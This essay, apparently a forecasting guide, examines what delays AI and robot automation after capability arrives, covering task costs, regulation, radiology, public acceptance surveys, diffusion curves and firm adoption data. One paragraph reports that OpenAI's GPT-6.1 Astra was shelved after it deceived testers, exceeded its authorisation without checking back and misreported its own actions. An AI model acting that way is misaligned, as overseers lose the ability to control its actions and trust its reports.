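cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate.

For example, suppose that an old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. A new one costs $5 per million, uses 200,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. Checking an attempt costs $5 of somebody's time. (These figures are invented.)

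| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Checking per attempt | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per completed task | $10.40 | $7.50 |

The price per token halves, but the token bill per attempt rises fivefold. The completed task still gets 28% cheaper because fewer failures need checking. If checking were free, the task would have become about three times as expensive, going from $0.40 to $1.25. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the price per token alone whether a completed task will get cheaper or more expensive.

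The price of a token depends on its type. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of AI agents that write code, 90–94% of the tokens were cached input, which is text the model has already processed and is billed at a discount. The agents' output made up only 2.5–3.6% of the tokens but at least half of the cost. An agent that writes longer answers can therefore cost much more even if its total token count barely changes.

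Computing often costs little compared with wages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks of the length that the models complete successfully half the time. This percentage has not risen as models have taken on longer tasks, so Redwood concludes that cost is not a further bottleneck on top of capability.

That conclusion is too strong for a firm that needs every task done. If a person does a task for $100 and a model attempts it for $3, having a person redo the half of attempts that fail raises the average cost to $53 before checking. Automation then saves money only if checking costs less than $47 per attempt. That may be easy for a program that either runs or doesn't, but it is harder for a legal opinion, which a lawyer may have to research again to check. None of the models in Hong's test met the standard for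 an employee, so supervision probably remains a large part of the cost for such work.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot has the same kinds of cost, but the buyer also has to pay for a body that wears out. The cost of an hour of robot work, measured by how much a person would get done in that time, is

hourly cost = [(price / life + yearly upkeep) / hours worked per year + share of time supervised × supervisor's hourly pay] / speed relative to a person.

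*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that NEO, the household robot from 1X, costs $20,000, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs help. The other inputs are assumptions: a three-year life, $2,000 a year for repairs and electricity, and remote operators who earn $20 an hour. A business uses the robot for 2,000 hours a year, and a household uses it for an hour a day.

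| | Works alone at a person's speed | Operator steers half the time | Operator steers half the time, robot works at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, 2,000 hours | $4.33 | $14.33 | $28.67 |
| Household, 365 hours | $23.74 | $33.74 | $67.49 |

For the business, the robot is cheaper than a $20-an-hour worker in the first two cases but not in the third. In the third case, even a free robot would cost more than the worker, because upkeep and the operator come to $22 per hour of human-equivalent work. Better software would therefore help that business more than cheaper hardware. The household's cost per hour is so high mainly because its robot is idle 23 hours a day.

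The calculation leaves out damage and installation. It also assumes that the list price covers the seller's costs, which may be wrong. eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* quotes a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that humanoids cost $30,000–150,000 each to manufacture. NEO's price is below that range. Manufacturing may have become cheaper since then, or 1X may be selling at a loss to get its robots into homes, in which case the price could rise.

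### Cheap labour and scarce labour

Robots sell for similar prices around the world, but wages differ widely between countries. Suppose the business's robot works as fast as a person, and an operator abroad, paid $4 an hour, steers it half the time. The robot then costs $6.33 an hour in any country. That is far less than a cleaner costs in a country where the rate is $25 an hour, but more than one costs where the rate is $4. Even a robot that needed no operator would be slightly too expensive in the second country, at $4.33 an hour.

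If the machine's share of the cost fell by 20% a year and wages stayed the same, the steered robot would break even in the low-wage country about three and a half years later. The two countries could therefore adopt a capability years apart even if it appears in both on the same day. With remote steering, the adoption date in the rich country also depends on wages where the operators live.

A shortage of workers can make automation worthwhile sooner, even if wages don't rise. A hotel that can't find enough cleaners at $20 an hour may leave rooms empty. If each missing hour of cleaning costs it $60 in lost bookings, a slow robot that does the same work for $28.67 is worth buying. The hotel saves no wages, so the benefit counts in the break-even rule as a gain in output. A forecaster who compares the robot's cost only with the advertised wage would overlook the hotel's reason to buy one.

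### Cost is already part of HLMI

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to work "unaided" and "more cheaply" than people, so the AI Impacts date for HLMI already includes the time needed for machines to become cheaper than labour and to work without supervision. A forecaster who adds years for either is counting them twice, but can still add time for legal permission, acceptance and the spread of use.

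The survey's single tasks, by contrast, have no cost condition. A forecast of when laundries will use folding robots therefore has to take the survey's estimate for the task and add the time until the robots cost less than human labour.

Even the definition of HLMI doesn't specify whose wages the machines have to undercut. A respondent thinking of electricians in America may have given an earlier date than one thinking of electricians in India. A forecaster who uses the HLMI date for a low-wage country can reasonably add some time for the difference in wages, but should say so, since some respondents may already have allowed for that difference.

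## Law, liability and whether people accept the machine

A hospital may have software that reads scans well and costs less than a radiologist, and still pay a radiologist to read every scan. The law may require it, there may be no agreement on who pays for the software's mistakes, the staff may object, or patients may want a doctor. Different people control each of these barriers, and removing one may leave the others in place, but forecasters often merge them into "regulation" or "social acceptance" and add a single delay of a few years.

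Legislators and regulators decide whether AI may read scans on its own, just as they decide whether robotaxis and driverless trucks may operate. In April 2026, Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* reported that Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, told a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" and save a lot of money if the rules allowed it. In his view, the software is ready but the law prevents hospitals from using it this way.

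Legal permission to use a machine doesn't settle who pays when it is wrong. A patient can sue a radiologist who misses a tumour, and the radiologist has insurance for that. If no radiologist has looked at the scan, the hospital or the software maker might have to pay, or the patient might get nothing. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that it is still unclear how AI could be held responsible for a missed diagnosis. Insurers who can't estimate how often they would have to pay may charge a high premium or refuse cover. The premium counts as a cost in the break-even rule. A refusal can stop a hospital from using the machine even where the law allows it.

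Professions and individual workers can resist too. *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, answered Katz that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale and that doing so would shift the risk to patients. Radiologists know better than most people where the software fails, but they also have the most to lose if it succeeds, so a forecaster should check their arguments rather than accept or dismiss them because of who makes them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports that 28% of workers expressed fears, concerns or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work. This measures mood and doesn't show that any of them blocked a tool.

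Customers may prefer a person to a machine, and how strongly they do can depend on the machine's role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 46.9 points when its role was to follow moral rules and 34.5 when it had to make moral decisions. Of the participants who considered the decision-making role, 52% wrote that moral situations are too emotional or complex for a machine, compared with 33% of those who considered the rule-following role. A company might therefore meet less resistance if it sold the same software as a rule checker rather than a moral decision-maker, although the participants in this experiment weren't buying anything.

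### The developer's decision to release

These barriers matter only once the developer releases the machine. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking back, and in some tests it misreported its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds.

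OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra to do complex tasks with less human help. If it was the first model able to do some task, the capability milestone for that task was reached while nobody outside the company could use the model. The delay may be short, since Hong's test of AI on Epoch AI's office work includes a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. But forecasters who estimate an adoption lag from the date of a laboratory result should allow some time for release, and probably more than they did before 2026.

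### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

In his 2016 career advice about radiology, Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would overtake radiologists within ten years. That deadline has now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Hinton clarified in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis.

He was at least partly right about that narrower claim, and early. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that current systems can also measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and that some suggest diagnoses. In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that its software for drafting chest X-ray reports had received a "breakthrough" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration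 (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The designation is meant to speed up access, but it does not yet allow the company to sell the software. A clinician would still approve every report.

This doesn't show that software can read every scan as well as a radiologist. A model that is excellent at detecting pneumonia may miss a broken rib on the same scan. The company Qure.ai says the FDA has cleared its products for just over 40 findings (*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026)), and a radiologist has to be ready for many more.

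The number of authorised products is also a poor measure of how much of the job they cover. According to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 came through its radiology panel. Pouyan Golshani, who led the count, thinks radiology attracts developers because its images were already digital and in standard formats, and says the concentration of devices there doesn't mean the radiologist's job is close to automation. AuntMinnie reports that roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way.

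Payment rules discourage American hospitals from letting software read scans alone. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Hospitals can bill Medicare for some AI analyses that help doctors, such as measuring lung nodules, but they would lose the payment for the scan if software replaced the radiologist. This would remain true even if the FDA authorised a fully autonomous reader.

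The regulator hasn't settled its rules for the newest systems either. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests assessing the devices' competence roughly the way medical schools assess doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. The public had until 19 October to comment.

Europe may be further along. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that in September 2026 the company Vara obtained certification for software that can report normal breast screenings in 32 countries without a radiologist looking at them. This comes from a short round-up on an AI news site, so it needs confirming. If it is right, Europe will be a test of Katz's claim that the law is the obstacle. If screening programmes are allowed to use the software alone and few do, then cost, liability, staff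 or patients must be holding them back.

Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that when software speeds up the reading, they spend more time on this other work. Semafor credits AI with making radiologists more effective and therefore more in demand. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports instead that the tools need so much oversight and validation that they are not yet easing workloads. A study that Aidoc cites fits that report better. It found that the time outpatients wait for someone to interpret their scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, though its data end before the newest tools arrived.

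Part of the oversight problem is psychological. Doctors tend either to rely on the software too much or to dismiss it when it is right, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Wu points out that doctors can delegate a task safely only if they know it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. If so, hospitals will have to keep training people to read scans for as long as they want people to check the software.

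The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives their average pay as $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and counts 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to a blog post that quotes Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). The post gives average pay as $520,000, probably the previous year's figure, since a 9% rise to $571,000 implies about $524,000 the year before. Hospitals also lack technologists to operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts that shortage at 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area alone.

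AI may have reduced the need for radiologists despite these figures. Americans have got older and more of them have health insurance, so demand for scans would have grown anyway, and hospitals might have needed even more radiologists without the software. But the figures do show that Hinton's career advice was wrong, since a doctor who ignored it and began training in 2016 would have finished in time for the shortage.

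### What Americans say they would accept

Most jobs have no ten-year record like this one, so forecasters ask people what they would accept. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that participants rated each occupation in their sample twice, first assuming today's AI and then imagining AI that does the job better than people at a lower cost. They also answered questions about moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever its benefits.

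The two ratings separate people who doubt that AI can do a job well from people who object on principle. Someone who rejects an AI bookkeeper today but accepts a better and cheaper one was worried about performance, while someone who rejects an AI priest both times probably objects on principle.

| Public attitude to automating the occupation | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Supports it with today's AI | 30% |
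| Supports it only if AI is better and cheaper than people | 28% |
| Doesn't support it even then, but without strong moral objections | about 30% |
| Finds it morally repugnant | 12% |

The third row is the difference between two figures in SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article that a Shanghai university reposted. It says that the public remains ambivalent about or opposed to automating nearly 42% of occupations, including the 12%. On the repugnance scale, which runs from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and file clerks 2.17, according to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Athletes scored 5.52, perhaps because a race between machines is a different product. (The AI Impacts surveys exclude work of this kind, as they exclude jury service.)

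People object far less to AI that helps a worker than to AI that replaces one. About 94% of respondents favoured AI assistance with today's technology, and almost 96% favoured it with a better version. A church could therefore still automate its accounts even if people object to an AI priest.

The percentages count occupations, not workers, so "58% of occupations" could cover much more or much less than 58% of jobs. Results for single occupations are also imprecise. The 23,570 ratings work out to about 25 per occupation, and if the answers were yes or no, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Friis and Riley changed quality and price together, so their comparison can't show how many people would accept a machine that is better but costs the same. Since participants had just rated the same occupation, some may have raised their second rating because they thought the new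 description was meant to elicit a higher one.

Asking people for their reasons is another way to separate the two kinds of objection. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) collected written answers about several uses of AI, including replacing workers, and sorted them into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats some actions as right or wrong in themselves. Improving the machine can resolve cost-benefit objections but probably not rule-based ones. Researchers can also learn from a written reason, but not from a rating alone, that someone rejects an AI therapist because of data leaks.

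### Housework forecasts from Britain and Japan

Forecasters can also take acceptance into account when the question doesn't mention it. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked AI experts what share of the time people spend on 17 household tasks could be automated in five and ten years. Ekaterina Hertog of Oxford University led the British side of the project. The experts included 29 from the UK and 36 from Japan, according to AI Magazine's *Real-world tasks automated by AI give humans free time bonus*.

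The researchers told the experts to consider only technical feasibility. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 65 experts, 57 did so, between September 2020 and June 2021.

On average, the experts expected 39% of the time spent on a task to be automatable within ten years. The figure was 59% for grocery shopping, 44% for ironing and folding, and 21% for physical childcare. Individual experts' averages ranged from 9% to 72%, so a smaller panel could easily have produced a very different overall average.

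Many experts didn't set acceptance aside, although they were asked to. When they explained why care work was hard to automate, they mostly wrote about social acceptance, the child's development and privacy. One began, "I know you said not to consider whether people would want the tasks automating", and argued that what people want determines which products companies develop. This supports the suspicion that some respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also took acceptance into account.

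The expert has a good point that a household robot nobody would buy may never get the investment it needs, so low acceptance could delay the capability itself. An instruction to consider only feasibility can't remove this effect, because developing a machine takes investment.

The British experts were more optimistic than the Japanese ones, but almost all of the difference comes from the men.

| Share of time automatable within ten years | UK | Japan |
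|---|---|---|
| Women's average | 38.0% | 37.5% |
| Men's average | 45.6% | 35.3% |
| All experts | 42% | 36% |

(The paper's discussion describes the British ten-year estimates as 33% higher. That matches the five-year averages of 32% and 24%; the ten-year gap is about 17%.)

If experts in the two countries differed in technical knowledge, the women's forecasts would probably differ too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert positions leave most housework to their wives and so see little demand for expensive machines. The men themselves cited low demand and high cost. This interpretation is tentative because the 65 participants form small groups when split by country and sex, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. Still, it gives forecasters a reason to check who is on an expert panel.

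### Whether attitudes predict use

Riley warns that people may feel less comfortable with automation once it happens, and he and Friis didn't ask respondents about their own jobs. The public also doesn't decide most of these cases. An employer can replace its file clerks without asking anyone, and a hospital that wants to replace radiologists needs a change in the law more than it needs majority support.

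One direct comparison suggests that attitudes are a poor guide to use. *Future of Work with AI Agents* compared workers' ratings of how much they wanted AI to automate 844 tasks with use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use.

This shows that wanting automation isn't enough, but it is a weak test of whether attitudes matter. Those occupations may employ few people, or their workers may want help with tasks that a chatbot of early 2025 couldn't do. Employers may also have blocked the website. A better test would compare occupations of similar size in which AI is equally capable and cheap, and check whether it spreads more slowly where people find it repugnant.

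National attitudes toward robots and AI don't always match the appliances people own either. In surveys that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite, 63% of British respondents agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, compared with 23% in Japan. Yet 41% of British households owned a dishwasher in 2011, while 25% of Japanese households did in 2014. Smaller kitchens in Japan may explain part of this. The researchers also cite a finding that Japanese households are more likely to own a dishwasher when the woman earns more, while the man's income makes no such difference. Ownership therefore seems to depend on which member of the household has the money and who does the washing up, which surveys of attitudes toward robots don't measure.

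For now, people's stated attitudes seem more useful for predicting which occupations will be automated first than for predicting when. It would be surprising if AI replaced priests before file clerks, but a repugnance score of 5.91 can't be converted into a date for an occupation's automation.

### Delay, ceiling or veto

A forecaster can model a barrier to adoption in three ways. A delay moves the whole forecast later by a fixed number of years. A ceiling limits the share of the work that machines will ever do. A veto stops all use until somebody lifts it, which has some chance of happening each year.

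Let A(n) be the share of a job's hours that machines would do n years after they become capable of it, if nobody objected. A delay of d years changes this to A(n − d), and a ceiling c changes it to c × A(n). If a veto has a yearly chance h of being lifted, the probability that it has gone after n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

The table compares the three with invented figures.

| Years after the capability | No barrier | Delay of five years | Ceiling of 60% | Veto with a 10% yearly chance of being lifted |
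|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% of hours | 0% | 12% | 41% chance that use may begin |
| 10 | 60% of hours | 20% | 36% | 65% chance |
| 15 | 90% of hours | 60% | 54% | 79% chance |

The ceiling allows more automation than the delay after ten years but less after fifteen, so the kind of barrier a forecaster assumes can matter as much as its size.

Adding a delay to a forecast makes sense for temporary barriers, such as a union contract with an end date or the time insurers need to collect claims data. Objections about performance are also temporary, but a forecast that starts from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already accounts for them, because HLMI is close to the better and cheaper AI that Friis and Riley asked participants to imagine.

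A ceiling on adoption is a good way to model lasting preferences that differ between customers. If a third of patients will always pay extra for a human therapist, AI can't take over the whole profession. Americans consider 12% of occupations off-limits, which could serve as a rough ceiling of 88%, but forecasters would need to weight occupations by hours worked before applying it to employment. The ceiling can also move as people get used to machines, so forecasters shouldn't treat it as permanent just because survey researchers classify an objection as one of principle.

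Laws and release decisions are usually vetoes. Medicare's requirement for a doctor's final reading, for example, either applies in full or not at all. If such a rule had a 10% chance of being lifted each year, it would last ten years on average. A forecaster who entered it as a fixed ten-year delay would give autonomous reading no chance of starting within five years, when the chance would be 41%.

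The yearly chance that the rule is dropped is hard to estimate, but similar rules elsewhere give a starting point. If ten countries had each required a doctor's reading for ten years and two had dropped the rule, that would be two changes in at most 100 country-years, or about 2% a year. The forecaster can raise this figure for a growing shortage of radiologists or a successful trial abroad, and lower it if the profession has influence over the people who write the rule. Assuming a constant yearly chance is a simplification, because a scandal or a good result from Europe could change it suddenly.

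## How use spreads after the first deployment

Use of a machine can take years to spread even where it is legal, welcome and cheaper than labour. Buyers have to hear about it, see it work for somebody else, and reorganise their work around it. Early buyers are few, but their experience persuades others. Growth therefore speeds up at first and slows once most of the likely buyers have the machine. Economists call this path an S-curve and often describe it with the logistic function:

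share = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))).

Here t is the date, and the share can be of firms, homes or work hours. K is the level at which the share levels off. The midpoint, t0, is the date when the share reaches half of K and grows fastest. The parameter r sets how fast use spreads. While use is still rare, the share multiplies by about e^r every year, so an r of 0.5 means growth of about 65% a year.

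The speed, r, also determines how long the main part of the spread takes. The share reaches 10% of the ceiling when exp(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, which is ln(9)/r years before the midpoint. It reaches 90% when that term equals 1/9, which is ln(9)/r years after the midpoint. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2 × ln(9)/r, or about 4.4/r years. With an r of 0.5, that is nearly nine years.

Early data say little about the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the formula is almost the same as

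share ≈ K × exp(−r × t0) × exp(rt).

Early in adoption, a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint produces the same numbers as one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. The two separate only when the curve with the low ceiling begins to flatten.

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks about their AI use, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results. The share of firms with employees that had used AI rose from 17.3% in the period ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the period ending 4 October 2026. Logistic curves with very different ceilings pass through both points, so we can't tell from these two figures alone how widely firms will eventually use AI.

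| Assumed ceiling | r | Midpoint | Share in mid-April 2026 | Share in October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% of firms | 1.00 | November 2025 | 21.0% | 35% |
| 50% of firms | 0.69 | October 2026 | 20.7% | 47% |
| All firms | 0.50 | December 2028 | 20.6% | 71% |

The three curves are less than half a percentage point apart in April 2026 but 36 points apart by 2030. The survey result dropped by 1.4 points between two periods early in 2026, so it is too noisy to distinguish the curves that April.

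The actual figure for April was 19.8%, below all the curves, because growth sped up during the year. This counts slightly against the 35% ceiling, since logistic growth slows after reaching half its ceiling. But changes of pace in this survey have misled people before. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025 in which AI use by large firms seemed to be falling. In 2026, with a broader survey question, their reported use rose from about 30% in February to about 41% in October.

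Slow early growth can also make forecasts too low. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the older data and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He chose the date that best fit the data, so the break is tentative. According to Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, 4.6% of firms used AI at the start of 2024. Extending the slower trend from there would have given a forecast of less than 7% for September 2025, when the figure was 10%.

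A forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how many firms have work that the machine could do at a profit. The ceiling can also rise as the machine improves, and a curve fitted to data on the AI of 2026 does not account for that.

### How long earlier technologies took

Forecasters often take the speed of adoption from history, but historical lags start and end at different events.

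*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached about half roughly two decades later. At first, many factories put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the old shafts and belts. The large productivity gains came when factories gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building.

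Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. The 45 years don't include the time between a technology's arrival in a country and its use by most people there.

Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs found in a 2026 analysis that computing slightly reduced an industry's productivity growth for four years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12, at about 0.6 percentage points. The productivity boom appeared in national data 15 years after the personal computer went on sale in 1981.

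| Technology | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, US | First central power stations | Half of factories' mechanical power | About 40 |
| 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Adoption in a given country | 45 on average |
| Computers, by industry | Apparently the industry's own investment | Measurable productivity gains | 8 |
| Personal computers, US | First sales | Productivity boom in national data | 15 |

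The forecast depends on when the eight-year lag starts. Lichtenberg treats ChatGPT's launch in 2022 as the equivalent of the PC's in 1981, which puts the first gains from AI around 2030 and the peak around 2034. But national productivity growth was still flat in 1989, eight years after the PC's launch. The lag is easier to reconcile with that record if it starts when an industry invests. In that case, an industry that starts investing in AI in 2027 should see measurable gains around 2035.

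Peng attributes much of the delay to the need for firms to reorganise. Every dollar spent on computer hardware required at least $1.70 of other investment, including software, data systems and new ways of working. Firms didn't step up their spending on reorganisation until the mid-1990s. The industries that invested most in redesigning work gained the most, and they weren't always the earliest adopters. Firms are now investing in AI hardware faster than they did in computers at the same stage, but they seem to be reorganising more slowly, though official statistics may miss some of the spending on reorganisation.

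Some causes of the delay apply less to AI software. Chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s, and many uses of computers, above all the internet, became valuable only once enough people were connected. A firm that buys a chatbot subscription today already has the computers and network it needs, though a firm that buys robots still has to wait for the hardware.

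### What counts as using AI

At the end of 2026, depending on what one counts, AI use is either nearly universal or rare. The following sources count different things:

- Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports on an OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.
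- Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares surveys of American firms and individuals.
- *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the Census Bureau's firm survey and also weights firms by their number of employees.
- USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises a Census Bureau survey of households.

| What counts | Share | Where and when | Source |
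|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at least occasionally | 60–75% | Most OECD and G20 countries, published December 2026 | Nairametrics |
| Firms that use AI, according to their executives | 69% | Four countries, published early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| People who use generative AI for work | About 41% | US, November 2025 | Allen |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employees | 32% | US, November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
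| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 25.0% | US, late October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| People who use generative AI for work every day | Under 10% | International survey, published December 2026 | Nairametrics |
| People who used AI instead of hiring someone | 4.5% | US, June 2025 | USAFacts |
| Work hours with generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | US, August 2024 | Second Thoughts |

The adoption lag depends on which milestone is measured. Less than two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took almost four years for AI use to reach 25% of American firms. Fewer than a tenth of people use AI for work every day so far.

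Big firms use AI more, so weighting firms by employees raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore closes more than half of the gap between the 18% and the 41% of people who used generative AI for work. Employees who use a chatbot without telling their managers may account for some of the rest.

Adoption figures also depend on which firms are counted. Kosmo's *Immer mehr Firmen nutzen KI* (2026) gives Germany's official figure as 37%, up from 26% in 2025, but that figure covers only firms with at least ten employees. The American figure of 25% includes the smallest firms, so the two don't show that Germany is ahead. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Its data apparently come from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, and Ramp's customers may not resemble other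 firms.

A firm that uses AI may use it very little. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of small firms that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. In August 2026, 86% of them used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

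### The jump in the Census figures

The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose from about 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, mostly because the bureau changed its question. It had asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November it asked about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to answer customers' emails could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

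TechInformed notes that the change almost doubled reported use, so the two series are not directly comparable. Joining them would make the AI share appear to grow by about seven points in two months, faster than in the eleven months that followed. Multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 would also be a mistake, because the extra uses, such as marketing or bookkeeping, may have spread at a different pace from AI in production.

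The questionnaire's wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and "no" from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among firms that answered "yes" or "no", the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but a forecasting question about these figures should specify the survey wording and how to count firms that don't know.

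Firms' plans have recently been a good guide to their AI use six months later. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use had matched that by the end of June. The following winter, firms' answers implied that 22% would use AI within six months, and the figure in July was just under 22%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December to May, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. Actual use in late October was 25%, slightly above that range. TechInformed reports that in earlier years, use first fell short of firms' expectations and then exceeded them.

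### From possible tasks to finished products

The number of firms using AI doesn't show how much of their work they give it. Anthropic has compared the tasks that a language model could theoretically speed up, based on exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues, with the tasks for which people use Claude at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, a model could theoretically speed up 94% of tasks, while observed use of Claude covers 33%.

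To calculate the 33%, Anthropic counts a task fully if Claude does it automatically and as half a task if Claude assists a person. If people used Claude for every task but only as an assistant, the observed share would be about 50%. The figure also leaves out other companies' models. The theoretical 94% is based on language models of early 2023, so today's models could probably do more.

The gap has several causes. For example, a language model could theoretically speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic hasn't observed anyone using Claude for it. Models may not be good enough at some tasks, and legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks hold back others. The observed measure seems to add something to the theoretical one. For every ten points of observed exposure, the US government's forecast of an occupation's growth by 2034 is 0.6 points lower, and Anthropic found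 no such relationship for the theoretical scores alone. (This compares one forecast with another measure of exposure, so it doesn't show that either will prove right.)

Software development has the best data on how much of AI's work reaches customers. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, using a program trained to recognise AI-written code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what such code leads to. It follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier.

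Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions packaged for users). The gap was wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human work, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one can hardly replace the other. If both matter equally and both start at 1, output at a stage is

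output = [0.5 × AI⁻³ + 0.5 × human⁻³]^(−1/3).

If human work stays the same, doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of AI code raises it by only 26%. This example assumes equal weights for simplicity. Losses at successive stages add up, so a very large increase in code can lead to only a small increase in releases. A tool that could replace human reviewers might therefore raise output more than one that writes code ten times as fast.

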